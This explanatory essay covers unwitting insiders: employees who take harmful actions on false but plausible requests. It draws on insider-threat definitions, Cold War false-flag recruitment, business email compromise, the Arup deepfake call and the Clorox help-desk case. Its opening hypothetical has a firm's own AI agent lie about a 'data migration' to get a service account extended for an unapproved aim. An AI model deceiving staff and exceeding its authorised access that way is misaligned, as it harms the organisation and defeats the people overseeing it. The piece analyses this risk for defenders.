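# Unwitting insiders: employees given false work requests by AI agents

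## What an unwitting insider is and what the employee does not know

An unwitting insider is someone who harms an organisation through their authorised access to it while believing they are doing legitimate work. Nobody has bribed or threatened them, and they have no grudge. The idea belongs to the study of insider threat, which is harm that comes through people an organisation trusts. Most known examples involve a human deceiver, such as a fraudster who poses as the IT department. Many organisations now also run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. Those tools may include a way to message staff. An agent pursuing an aim that its organisation has not approved could reach a step that only a person can take and ask someone to take it.

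Suppose a firm has given an AI agent the routine work on its servers. The agent sends a systems administrator a request through the firm's usual ticket system. It says that a service account (a login used by software rather than a person) will lose its access to a database on Friday, and asks for an extension "for a data migration". The administrator has handled dozens of such requests. Extending accounts is part of the job, the agent belongs to the firm and really did send the ticket, and the firm does sometimes migrate data. The administrator grants the extension and writes "data migration" in the log. But no migration needs that account, and the agent is using the access for something nobody at the firm has approved.

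The administrator was wrong about one thing only, the reason.

### The terms

An insider is a person whose job gives them authorised access to an organisation's systems, money, information or premises, such as the administrator, a payroll clerk or a contractor with a door badge. The requester is the person or AI agent that asks the employee to act. A sensitive action is one that the employee has authority to take but that can cause serious harm if done for the wrong party or purpose. The administrator has permission to extend a service account, for example, because doing so is usually harmless.

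A pretext is a false identity or a false reason that makes a request look legitimate. The agent in the example needed only a false reason and made the request under its true name.

A concealment indicator is a sign that a person is hiding something, such as evasive answers, unexplained contacts or attempts to cover tracks. The administrator shows none. If a colleague asked about the extension, the administrator would answer openly, and the answer would match the log. The log entry is false, but the administrator wrote it in good faith.

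Some practitioners now use "insider" for software as well as people. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security company SailPoint, who includes "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". This usage has some merit, since the firm's agent has access and misuses its position. But it obscures the main question here, which is what the employee believed when they acted. It is simpler to keep "insider" for people and call the agent the requester.

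### Where existing definitions put the deceived employee

The most worked-out definition comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its 2013 version of "unintentional insider threat" had four parts:

1. a current or former employee, contractor or business partner
2. who has or had authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data
3. and who, by acting or failing to act, without malicious intent,
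4. causes harm, or substantially raises the probability of serious future harm, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or information systems.

CERT soon revised this definition. The CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) gives both versions. The newer one adds financial systems and other resources to the things an insider can harm, and puts "unwittingly" before "causes harm". The team added the word because these insiders act largely without knowing or understanding the effect of what they do.

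The administrator meets every part of the revised definition, as does an employee fooled by a stranger. According to a footnote, the definition is written from the insider's point of view and leaves out the perpetrator's. An employee can therefore meet it whether the deceiver is a criminal, a colleague or a piece of software.

The term "unintentional insider threat" is also wider than "unwitting insider". *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, illustrates what it means by malicious intent with a guard who fails to check every badge. He knowingly breaks a rule, meaning no harm, and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. CERT counts him as non-malicious, which seems right. But he knew he was skipping a check and might well be cagey if a supervisor asked about it, whereas the administrator skipped nothing.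 CERT classifies insiders by whether they intended harm, but anyone hoping to spot them by their guilty behaviour needs to know whether they thought the act was allowed.

CERT's working categories fit the example less well than its general definition does. Of the 110 unintentional cases CERT had collected by 2014, it placed 44 in a class for phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party) and other social engineering. It defined both branches of that class by "an outsider's electronic entry". The example involves no outsider, and the agent already had access to the invented firm's systems.

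The definition of pretexting also fits imperfectly. Greitzer and colleagues describe it as using a real or invented scenario to get people to disclose information or do things "that would be unlikely in ordinary circumstances", but the administrator's morning was ordinary. The same paper's broader definition of social engineering, manipulating people so that they unwittingly do something harmful to the organisation, does fit.

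The US Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) publishes a variant of CERT's definition that lacks the word "unwittingly" but adds physical facilities to the things an insider may have access to. The addition matters when an employee is asked to open a door or move equipment.

Unlike CERT, which defines the person, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the threat. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the mission, people, property or systems of the Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part. A more general version for other organisations also covers unintentional acts.

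The deceived employee therefore counts as an insider threat, but is harder to place within CISA's two kinds of unintentional threat, negligence and accident. Negligent insiders generally know the policy and choose to ignore it, for instance by letting someone follow them through a secure door. Accidental insiders mistype an email address or open an infected attachment in a phishing email. The administrator ignored no policy, which leaves accident, and the phishing example supports that choice. The fit is poor, though, because the administrator meant to extend that account, extended the right one, and would do the same again on the same information.

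MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has a category that comes closer. MITRE's *Our Approach* splits non-malicious insiders into the negligent, who know and do not care, the mistaken, who make genuine errors in the middle of a heavy workload, and the "outsmarted", whom an adversary influences in some new way before their employer can train them to look out for it. The administrator belongs with the outsmarted, more or less. (MITRE ties the category to novel tricks, but an old trick done well leaves the employee just as ignorant.)

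MITRE is concerned that organisations treat all of these people as negligent. It expects outsmarted employees to be more likely to feel helpless and stop being vigilant if their employer sends them for remedial training or reports them to their supervisor. MITRE bases this on experience and gives no figures. The claim seems plausible, and a firm that relies on its staff to report strange requests has reason to take it seriously.

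### Four cases, by what the person knows

Sorting people by what they believe at the moment they act gives four cases. The last two are the unwitting insiders.

| Case | What the person knows | Example | Holds a secret? | Could feel guilt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows the act is forbidden and knows whom it serves | An engineer sells designs to a rival and knows who the buyer is | Yes: the act and the buyer | Yes |
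| 2 | Knows the act is forbidden but is wrong about whom it serves | An official passes files to a supposed ally who works for a hostile state | Yes: the act and the supposed ally | Yes |
| 3 | Thinks the act is permitted but is wrong about who is asking | A doctor gives a password to someone posing as the IT department | No | No, unless the truth comes out |
| 4 | Thinks the act is permitted and is right about who is asking, but is wrong about the purpose | The administrator extends the account for the firm's own AI agent | No | No, unless the truth comes out |

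Case 1 is the recruited insider, who knowingly betrays the organisation for someone else. CISA calls this a collusive threat when the other party is outside the organisation. Case 2 is an official recruited under a false flag, a method long used in espionage, in which the recruiter deceives the official about which country or group they are helping. The official may be appalled to learn who received the files, but knew when handing them over that this was forbidden and had to be hidden from the employer, whoever the recipient was.

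CERT's definition is hard to apply to case 2. Someone who copies documents for what they believe is a friendly cause may intend no harm to their employer, and knowingly breaking a rule does not by itself make a person malicious, as the example of the careless guard shows. Classifying insiders by what they know avoids this problem.

The doctor in case 3 is a real example from CERT's 2014 collection. The doctor worked at a healthcare provider and gave login credentials to hackers claiming to be from the company's IT department, which potentially gave them access to patients' personal and clinical data. The entry is a few lines long and does not record what the doctor was thinking. If the doctor thought it was a normal IT request, the incident fits case 3. If the doctor knew that staff must never share passwords but did it anyway to save time, the doctor is closer to the guard, having knowingly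 committed a small breach without knowing about the large one.

The two "No" entries under "Holds a secret?" need some qualification. Greitzer and colleagues list "sensitive or confidential matter" among the usual appeals in social engineering. An employee who believes such an appeal may refuse to discuss the request with colleagues, which can look like concealment from outside. But the employee thinks the confidentiality is proper, and would probably discuss the request with anyone they thought entitled to hear about it. An employee can also come to have a secret later. If the administrator learns after a month that there was no migration, and says nothing for fear of blame, the administrator is then hiding something. The table describes people when they act, which is also when stopping them would do the most good.

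Cases 3 and 4 feel the same to the employee but differ in what a suspicious employee could find out. In case 3 the requester's identity is false, and the doctor could have exposed the fraud by ringing the real IT department. In case 4 the same call would confirm the request, because the agent is what it appears to be. The warning signs that Greitzer and colleagues list for social engineering include generic greetings, poor spelling, a strange sender and bogus web links. Most of these concern the sender or careless writing, and a ticket from the firm's own agent need not show any of them. To discover the problem, the employee would have to look beyond the message and check whether a migration exists and whether it needs that account.

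Case 4 can arise without AI, as when a manager has a clerk pay an invoice from the manager's own shell company. An AI agent could also put an employee in case 3 by posing as a human manager. But an agent inside the organisation can ask under its own name, which an outside fraudster normally cannot do.

### Two questions

Official guidance has begun to address AI in this area, mostly in cases 1 and 3. In September 2026 CISA updated its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the AI section warns of insiders with privileged access who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, and of external attackers who could use AI-generated phishing messages or deepfakes to deceive employees. SecureWorld points out that the guide does not cover the risk that an organisation's own AI systems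 create. It therefore seems to leave out false reasons that a firm's own agent gives to employees.

That gap matters little unless the invented example could happen. The example assumes that an agent would give a false reason and that an experienced administrator would accept it, and both assumptions need evidence. The first question is whether AI agents could get employees to take sensitive actions by giving them false reasons.

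The second question is whether anything about the employee would reveal it. Much insider-threat management assumes that something would. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA's updated guide is meant to help employees understand behavioural indicators that may signal a risk. The research behind such indicators tends to cover people who knew what they were doing. The seventh edition of CERT's guide to managing insider risk (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which the perpetrator was convicted or found liable. It counts unintentional incidents as one kind of insider threat, alongside fraud, sabotage and espionage. But courts presumably see few people whose only failing was to believe a reasonable request, and the CERT Insider Threat Team observed in 2014 that unintentional incidents went mostly unreported. If the table is right, an employee in case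 3 or case 4 has no guilty knowledge for a concealment indicator to pick up, and would look like any other employee who had completed a ticket.

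## False-flag recruitment in espionage

In false-flag recruitment, the "flag" is whoever the source believes they are working for. The term comes from ships that flew another nation's colours. Intelligence services on both sides of the Cold War used the method, and some of their sources worked for years for people they would have refused to help. The method seems a close precedent for the unwitting insider, though how close depends on what those sources believed about the act itself, as well as about whom they were serving.

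### How a service builds the deception

*How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (The Interpreter, 2020) summarises a manual on false-flag recruitment that the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, wrote in 1965 to train its officers. The manual's target was a foreign affairs adviser in the Austrian president's office, named as Hans Adolf Baumgarten, probably a pseudonym. The KGB first offered him money for information, and he refused. Officers had almost shelved his case when they learned that he was a German nationalist who loathed Hitler and wanted Austria to rejoin West Germany. A man with those views would not help the Soviet Union but might well help West Germany, so they chose the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, as the false flag.

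The KGB also had a recruiter suited to the false flag. Codenamed Safo, he wrote for a conservative West German newspaper, and the BND had already taken him on without realising that he worked for the KGB. He staged a chance meeting with Baumgarten at a ski resort in the Tyrol, travelling with an Austrian journalist called Krantzl, who knew Baumgarten slightly and could introduce them. Safo befriended Baumgarten, persuaded him to pass on privileged information, published it, and offered him a fee. Baumgarten protested, then took the money. Safo then recruited him, supposedly for the BND, which was a smaller step now that Baumgarten had already sold a leak.

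The false flag then limited what Safo could ask for. Someone who thought he worked for Bonn would expect questions about Austria's dealings with the Eastern Bloc, because that is what Bonn would want to know about. Moscow scarcely needed that information and wanted to know about Austria's dealings with the West, which Safo had no plausible reason to ask about.

The real BND was also a problem, because it told Safo to recruit Baumgarten on its behalf. Safo taped some of his meetings with Baumgarten, edited the recordings so that Baumgarten seemed to refuse, and sent them to the head of the BND as proof that the recruitment had failed.

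The KGB eventually abandoned the false flag. Safo had spent months posing as a disillusioned patriot, complaining that Bonn did America's bidding and gave jobs to former Nazis. This wore down Baumgarten's confidence but did not convert him. The officers then played him their edited tapes, and he carried on bitterly because they could expose him.

Every name in the manual is false, so nobody can check the story against other records. A defector from the FSB, one of the KGB's successors, told The Interpreter's writers that the manual is genuine and that his old academy still uses it. The manual is therefore good evidence of what the KGB taught its officers, but weaker evidence of what happened in Austria, because people who write training material have good reason to make a story neater than it was.

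### What the flag gains and how it fails

A false flag lets an intelligence service recruit people who would refuse to help it if they knew who it was. Jack Barsky, a former KGB sleeper agent quoted by the commercial spying site SPYSCAPE, says that many right-wing radicals gave information to the Soviets believing they were helping a Western ally such as Israel.

A false flag also protects the service if the source is caught, because the source can only name the organization the recruiter claimed to represent. The recruiter doesn't have to be an officer working out of an embassy, where counterintelligence is watching. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* covers another KGB manual, which recommends using local recruiters to approach people who work at American facilities, because locals attract less attention, know the social setting, and can more easily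 pretend to represent someone else.

None of the sources described below seems to have recognized the false flag and reported it, and defectors exposed at least two of them. This is weaker evidence that the method works than it looks, because a target who grew suspicious early and walked away would rarely result in a spy case.

### The BND and the old officers' club

Yuri Drozdov, the KGB general who ran its "illegals" (officers living abroad under invented identities), described an operation against the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Espionage History Archive's *Operation Scorpion* (2015) translates a 1995 article about it from the German magazine Focus. In the late 1960s the KGB needed to replace Heinz Felfe, a valued source in the BND whom the West Germans had exposed. It knew that the BND employed many former officers of Hitler's intelligence services, so it posed as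 a circle of former Wehrmacht officers who had met in South America and meant to found a right-wing conservative organisation in Germany.

In 1970 a man calling himself Hans Puschke met Heidrun Hofer, a BND secretary whose father had been a Wehrmacht captain. He told her that his friends would find information from BND headquarters very useful. She supplied missile positions, details of NATO planning and secret West German plans for a crisis. Drozdov says the KGB also learned from her which of her colleagues might join the circle.

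By Drozdov's account, that colleague was a BND officer of about 35 and the son of a senior Wehrmacht officer. Drozdov met him in Innsbruck in 1972, posing as a Baron von Höhenstein who had recently returned from exile. The recruit, codenamed D-104, was visibly proud to have joined a circle of conspirators. The two then discussed tradecraft and a system of secret communications. D-104 was wrong about who would read his reports, but he clearly knew that his employer must not find out about them.

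A defector's lead exposed Hofer in December 1976. (The translated article also dates her arrest to 1967, which cannot be right if she met Puschke in 1970.) She jumped from a sixth-storey window during questioning and was badly injured. Prosecutors never charged her, and the case lapsed in 1987, so no court tested what she had believed or done. The BND assumed that East Germany had run her.

The account of D-104 rests on Drozdov's word. He told Focus that D-104 had never been uncovered, had long since learned whom he really served, and had been told by the KGB that he would be safe if he kept quiet. He also said that Hofer's only role had been to protect D-104. That claim is convenient for Drozdov because Hofer, his known source, was caught. A former CIA specialist suggested to Focus that Drozdov might simply be taking revenge on the BND.

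### The secretaries

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, sent men to West Germany to start relationships with women who handled government secrets. The press called these men "Romeo spies". According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, West Germany prosecuted 40 women for espionage over four decades. Many of these cases involved no false flag, because the man eventually told the woman who his employer was and she carried on.

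The well-known case of Helge Berger, a secretary in the West German Foreign Ministry, is less useful here than it first appears. An unsourced blog post, *Romeo Spies* (2010), says that she believed her boyfriend, "Peter Krause", was a South African working for British intelligence. A former Wehrmacht soldier who spoke fluent English flew into Frankfurt to debrief her, posing as a senior British officer. She copied thousands of classified documents over six years and was sentenced to four and a half years.

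The same post makes at least one serious mistake. It says that a Romeo called Stöhler fell ill and died, then credits him with seducing a secretary who joined the chancellor's office in 1975. According to an article by Oliver Moody, which the NZ Herald republished from The Times of London, the same man (named there as Herbert Söhler) left West Germany for good around 1959 and lived only a few more years. There is better evidence for Berger's boyfriend, who arrived in Bonn in 1965 as an engineer supposedly back from South Africa, than for the claim that he said he worked for the British, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

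Margret Höke, who worked for five West German presidents and spied for the KGB, seems to have been an ordinary recruited insider rather than a false-flag recruit. The Los Angeles Times' *Secretary Who Spied for Soviets Gets Eight Yrs* (1987) reports her conviction without mentioning a false flag. She admitted spying for a Soviet agent over 15 years, though investigators had first described the man paying her as an East German, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Presidential Secretary Admits She Was a Spy*. Prosecutors said she received $18,333 in all, plus jewellery and foreign holidays, and the indictment listed a miniature camera in her lipstick and a hollowed-out hairbrush.

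In 1961, according to the CIA, the Stasi sent a theatre director to approach an interpreter at NATO's command centre in Paris, after three other men had failed. She gave him NATO secrets, believing that he was a Danish military intelligence officer and that the material was therefore going to a NATO ally. This belief did not stop her from feeling guilty about the spying, as well as the affair, and she wanted to confess. The Stasi provided a Danish-speaking man posing as a priest, who absolved her and encouraged her to go on spying.

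Other women thought they were helping to promote peace. In 1977 a translator at the American embassy met a man who claimed to be a scientist at a research company devoted to world peace. She passed him thousands of secret documents over 12 years and never asked what he did with them. In 1996 a court gave her a two-year suspended sentence and a fine, and the judge blamed her "blind adoration" of the man.

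The blog post *Romeo Spies* describes an even milder outcome for Helen Anderson, an English secretary who stole NATO documents from a US Army base for her lover, a supposed peace activist. She got two weeks of community service because she could show that she did not know he was a communist spy. If that is accurate, each court was lenient with a deceived woman but did not treat her as innocent.

### The scientist and the supposed Mossad officer

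Police and security services also use false flags to test people they suspect. These cases usually leave a court record. One such suspect was Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had worked on defence and space projects and held clearances up to top secret. An investigation into his fraud against government agencies had led officials to suspect him of misusing government information.

On 3 September 2009 an undercover FBI employee rang Nozette and claimed to be an officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The Department of Justice's *Noted Scientist Sentenced to 13-Year Prison Term for Attempted Espionage* (2012) describes what followed. Nozette said the same day that he would supply classified information for money and a passport to a country that would not extradite him to the United States. Over the next few weeks he collected $10,000 in cash from agreed drop-off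 sites and handed over secret and top secret material, some of it about satellites and early warning systems. At the final meeting he asked for larger payments and said he had "sort of crossed the Rubicon". The FBI arrested him soon afterwards.

Nozette pleaded guilty to attempted espionage and received 13 years for that and his fraud and tax offences. The indictment alleged no wrongdoing by Israel. His lawyers argued, in a filing reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nozette Was Manipulated by FBI, His Attorneys Say*, that he had never committed actual espionage and would not have considered it without the FBI's manipulation. They may be right that he would not have spied unprompted, but his request for a passport to a country without extradition shows that he knew he was committing a crime.

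### Why a false flag leaves the secret in place

A false flag changes who the source thinks will benefit, but it does not give the source permission to share information. Hofer's employer had not authorised her to brief a club of old officers or the KGB, and NATO had not authorised its interpreter to pass information to Denmark through a boyfriend. A source who knows they lack permission has to hide the documents, the meetings and any money, whichever country they think they are helping. Recruiters generally help with the hiding, as the baron did in Innsbruck.

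So these people belong in case 2 of the earlier table. Their secret also gives the recruiter leverage if the deception fails. When Baumgarten and D-104 learned that the recruiter's claimed allegiance was false, they could not go to their employers without admitting what they had already done for the party they thought they were serving.

Some sources probably felt little guilt because they thought that helping an ally or a peace group was barely wrong. But even a source who felt justified could need to hide the work from a supervisor. Guilt and secrecy usually occur together in these cases, but the traces, such as cash, copies and unexplained trips, come from the secrecy.

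In one case from the Stasi archives, the target did not keep the relationship secret. Erna Knaupmeier was a telephonist in the West German chancellery in the 1950s. Moody, drawing on research by the historian Gunnar Take, describes how a Stasi agent named Albert Weissbach got to know her while posing as a salesman of hairdressing products and kitchenware. When the relationship became intimate, she reported it to her superiors. Their background check found nothing wrong because he had taken his stepfather's surname before the mission. She also reported his disappearance after the Stasi recalled him in 1962, and her superiors did not punish her.

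She seems to have given him little intelligence, but through her he met her colleague Margarete Breitbach, whom the Stasi then targeted. Breitbach's lover, Söhler, eventually told her that he was a Soviet agent. This was still a false flag of a sort, since he worked for the Stasi. She agreed to spy, though the lie could hardly have eased her conscience.

The two colleagues illustrate the difference fairly well. Breitbach had something to hide from the day she agreed, although she was wrong about which service she was helping. Knaupmeier did everything an employer could ask. Her honesty led to a check, which failed because it relied on a name the deceiver had supplied.

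### People who thought the task itself was innocent

The deceiver has to lie about the task to spare a person the need for secrecy. Krantzl, the journalist at the ski resort, is a small example from Safo's operation. The KGB needed him to spot an acquaintance and offer to introduce his friend. He did not know that Baumgarten would be there, let alone that the meeting had been planned. Safo had picked him partly because he was guileless. He had nothing to conceal, since introducing two people at a hotel is ordinary.

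Dickson Yeo lied about the task more systematically. Yeo, a Singaporean who had worked for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power. On Chinese intelligence's instructions, he set up a fake consultancy, advertised jobs online and paid Americans, some of them in government or the armed forces, to write reports, which he told them were for clients in Asia. Writing a paid report for a consultancy is an ordinary professional sideline, and a writer who used only public knowledge might have had no reason to hide it.

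The facts Yeo admitted in his plea do not show that all his writers felt that way. One, a State Department employee, feared losing his pension if the department found out that he had given Yeo information. The employee was wrong about who the client was, but he already had something to hide from his employer, which puts him nearer to case 2. The same cover story can apparently produce both kinds of writer, depending on what they think the rules allow.

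A recent German investigation faces the same difficulty. DW reports that two former defence officials are suspected of giving a woman official information that was apparently going to Russian intelligence, and that it is unclear whether they knew where it was going. Even if they did not know, it would still matter whether they thought they were allowed to tell her.

Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, was killed at Kuala Lumpur's airport in February 2017 when two women, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show, and their lawyers said men had paid them for harmless pranks before. Prosecutors argued that the women's hurry to wash their hands afterward suggested they knew about the poison.

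No court decided between these accounts. In 2018 the trial judge found enough evidence to require the women to present a defence. The following March prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah, and in April Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. The prank story therefore remains the women's own account. If it is true, they carried out an assassination in front of airport cameras without guilt because they were deceived about both what they were doing and whom they were doing it for.

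Espionage history supports the idea that people can work for years without knowing whom they serve. It gives much less support to the idea that they will feel innocent and behave openly, which requires deceiving them about the act itself. The examples of that kind of deception in this section are an introduction at a hotel, some paid reports and a disputed prank. None involves an employee repeatedly taking a sensitive action in the belief that it was part of the job.

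The gap may have a simple explanation. Intelligence services mostly want documents, and a secret document usually has its classification printed on it, so an employee who copies one for an outsider knows that this is forbidden. A request to extend a service account or pay an invoice has no such warning.

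## Pretexting and business email compromise

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which someone uses a forged or hijacked business message to get an employee to send money or data. The fraudster usually poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. Paying invoices is a routine part of an accounts clerk's job, so a clerk who believes the message has no reason to conceal the payment. People use other pretexts to persuade a help desk to reset a password or a phone company to release someone's call records.

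The best evidence on how employees and their employers behave in these frauds comes from an October 2018 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, on nine listed companies that had lost money to BEC. The SEC investigated whether the companies had broken the law by having weak internal accounting controls, which include the rules on who may authorise a payment. A law firm's summary, Covington's *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018), puts the combined losses at about $100 million and says the SEC took no enforcement action. Debevoise's *SEC Investigation Report* (2018) says each company lost at least $1 million and two lost more than $30 million.

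The nine cases show what happened inside companies that had payment rules and still lost large sums. Because all nine companies lost money, the cases cannot show how often such requests fail.

### Six stages, from research to discovery

The fraudster first has to learn who pays suppliers, who approves large transfers and which bills are due. Company websites and professional profiles supply some of this. In several of the SEC's cases, the fraudsters broke into a supplier's email account and wrote to the victim's purchasing staff, who told them about real orders and invoices. At this stage the employee sees either nothing or an ordinary question about an order. Frauds seem rarely to fail at this point, though a company can hardly count the enquiries that nobody noticed. Poor research does cause the fraudster trouble later. The SEC found that emails from fake executives typically went to mid-level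 staff who had no role in the kind of deal described and rarely heard from that executive.

Next the fraudster takes on an identity, either by imitating an executive's email address or by writing from a supplier's hijacked account. In the first case, the employee sees a familiar name with a slightly wrong address, which an alert reader can catch. Many of the fake executives in the SEC's cases also made spelling and grammar mistakes. In the second case, the message comes from the supplier's correct address, perhaps in the middle of a conversation that began with the real supplier, so checking the sender's details will not reveal the fraud.

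The request also has to fit the employee's normal duties. Requests from fake executives fit rather poorly. They asked for wire transfers abroad to complete a secret deal, which would have been unusual for most of the nine companies, although all had some foreign business. Requests from fake suppliers fit much better because nearly everything in them was true. The company had ordered the goods and owed the money, and only the bank account was new. Purchasing staff passed the new details to the accounts department, which updated its records and paid. Employees in both departments did their jobs properly, but with one false piece of information. This kind of request usually fails only if a change of bank details triggers a separate check.

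Fraudsters then try to discourage checks. The fake executives set deadlines of a few days and told employees to keep the deal from their colleagues. At least one claimed that the SEC was supervising the transaction. The employee believes that someone senior has given them an important, confidential job. A single conversation with the real executive would end the fraud, but many recipients asked no questions, even when the deal was far outside their work and the requests went on for weeks. Psychological experiments on obedience and trust help explain some of this behavior. Fraudsters posing as suppliers need less pressure, since few people query a bill they were expecting.

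The fifth stage is the action itself, where the company's controls should stop a bad payment. The companies had such controls, but Gibson Dunn (2018) quotes the SEC's finding that the frauds succeeded partly because staff "did not sufficiently understand the company's existing controls" or missed signs that the emails were unreliable. One accounting employee got round a dual-authorisation rule, under which two people must approve a payment, by telling unqualified subordinates to sign. Another misread the company's table of spending limits and thought he had an approval power that belonged to the chief financial officer. In two cases, the person deceived was as senior as the chief accounting officer.

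A careful second approver or a bank can stop the fraud at this point. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a city government office in Oregon that wired more than $6 million to a fraudster in 2025. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of an earlier fraud against a home buyer in Missouri, and it asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

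The deceived employee is often the last to suspect fraud. The SEC described one company that lost more than $45 million in 14 payments to a fake executive over several weeks before a foreign bank raised the alarm. Another paid eight fraudulent invoices totaling $1.5 million over several months, and found out when the real supplier complained that it hadn't been paid. Suppliers commonly give customers weeks or months to pay, so the fraud can go unnoticed for that long. According to the legal-news site JD Supra, some of the schemes were discovered only when police or other third parties stepped in.

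The SEC did not accuse these employees of disloyalty, and many of them appear to have believed they were helping their employer. But the employee who told subordinates to sign seems to have knowingly got round a rule, much like CERT's guard who skips a badge check. Others kept the deal from colleagues because the supposed chief executive had asked them to. They were not hiding any wrongdoing of their own, but a colleague might have noticed that they were guarded. The purchasing and accounts staff who dealt with fake suppliers are closer to purely unwitting insiders, and the SEC found fewer warning signs in those cases.

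NYU's *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* highlights the SEC's emphasis on training and its remark about "human vulnerabilities that rendered the control environment ineffective". Training would probably have helped the man who misread his own authority, but it is less clear how it would have helped a clerk who received a correct invoice from a correct address.

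### The scale, and what the figures leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, counted 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558, or about $123,000 per complaint. Complaints rose by about 16% from 21,442 in 2024, and losses rose by 10%. Some accounts mistakenly pair the 2024 complaint count with the 2025 losses. BEC made up 2.5% of all complaints to IC3 but nearly 15% of all losses, the second-largest share after investment fraud.

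The FBI found references to AI in 135 BEC complaints, roughly 0.5 per cent of the total. Losses in those complaints came to $30,256,592, roughly 1 per cent of all BEC losses. The average loss was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for BEC as a whole, but with so few complaints, a handful of large frauds could account for the difference.

The AI figure is probably much too low. IC3 labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions AI, so someone generally has to have suspected that AI was used. A clerk who paid because of a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. The FBI similarly thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved.

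The BEC total is also incomplete because an unknown number of victims never report, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so when a deceived help-desk worker lets in a ransomware gang, it may well count the complaint as ransomware. Its definition of BEC refers to unauthorised transfers of funds, so it probably doesn't cover an employee who sent data or granted access.

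The total of 24,768 BEC complaints also includes some from people who are not insiders, such as home buyers who wired money to a fake lawyer. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the complaints, and the FBI does not separate those reporting for a business from those reporting a personal loss. The total is therefore not a count of deceived employees; there were probably many thousands of them, but the data do not support a more exact figure.

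And nobody files a complaint about a fraud they have not noticed.

### A video call at Arup

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but then received an invitation to a video call. Everyone else on the call was fake, but they looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues.

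The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, totaling about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. According to police, the fraudsters had made the images in advance from existing footage. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the call abruptly, so the fake colleagues never had to hold much of a conversation. The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee checked with head office.

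The employee was careful enough to notice the warning sign that security training tells people to look for, but was then reassured by seeing several colleagues, which seemed sensible. The mistake was accepting that reassurance over a channel the fraudsters had arranged. A call to head office on a known number a week earlier would presumably have prevented the loss.

This one fraud cost nearly as much as the total losses reported in all the AI-linked BEC complaints that the FBI's IC3 received in 2025. The complaint data are not enough to tell whether frauds this large are very rare or many of them are missing from the AI-linked count.

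### Password resets at Clorox

The harm to Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, began with hackers breaking into its network in August 2023 rather than with a payment. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company that had run its help desk for about a decade, for roughly $380 million.

Clorox says the hackers telephoned the help desk and asked for password resets. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025) describes three partial call transcripts from the lawsuit in which staff agree to a caller's requests, allegedly without asking for an employee number, a manager's name or any other proof of identity. Business Today (2025) reports the allegation that the hacker called twice as the same employee and got a password reset on the second call by mentioning trouble with remote access. According to The Record, Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials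 without first verifying who they were.

If the allegations are right, the staff handled an everyday request from someone they took to be a locked-out colleague. The pretext was the same kind that fooled the doctor in CERT's collection, except that the doctor's caller posed as the IT department and this one posed as an employee who needed its help. The staff may have known the rule requiring an identity check and ignored it, or they may have worked on a desk where nobody followed it and skipping the check would have felt like normal service. The reported transcripts do not show which explanation is correct.

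Cognizant denies that it was at fault. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and in a statement reported by Cyber Daily it called Clorox's internal security "inept". This reply has some merit even if Clorox is right about the calls, because the damage an intruder can do after getting in through a password reset depends partly on the company's internal defences.

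Clorox originally made four claims against Cognizant: breach of contract, failure to deal fairly and in good faith, gross negligence and deliberate misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). On 25 March 2026, Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge had thrown out the misrepresentation claim but let most of the case continue. The court also declined to strike out the damages claim at this early stage, according to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*. The companies' 2013 contract limited damages, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. The rulings determine what Clorox may try to prove but do not establish what happened on the calls.

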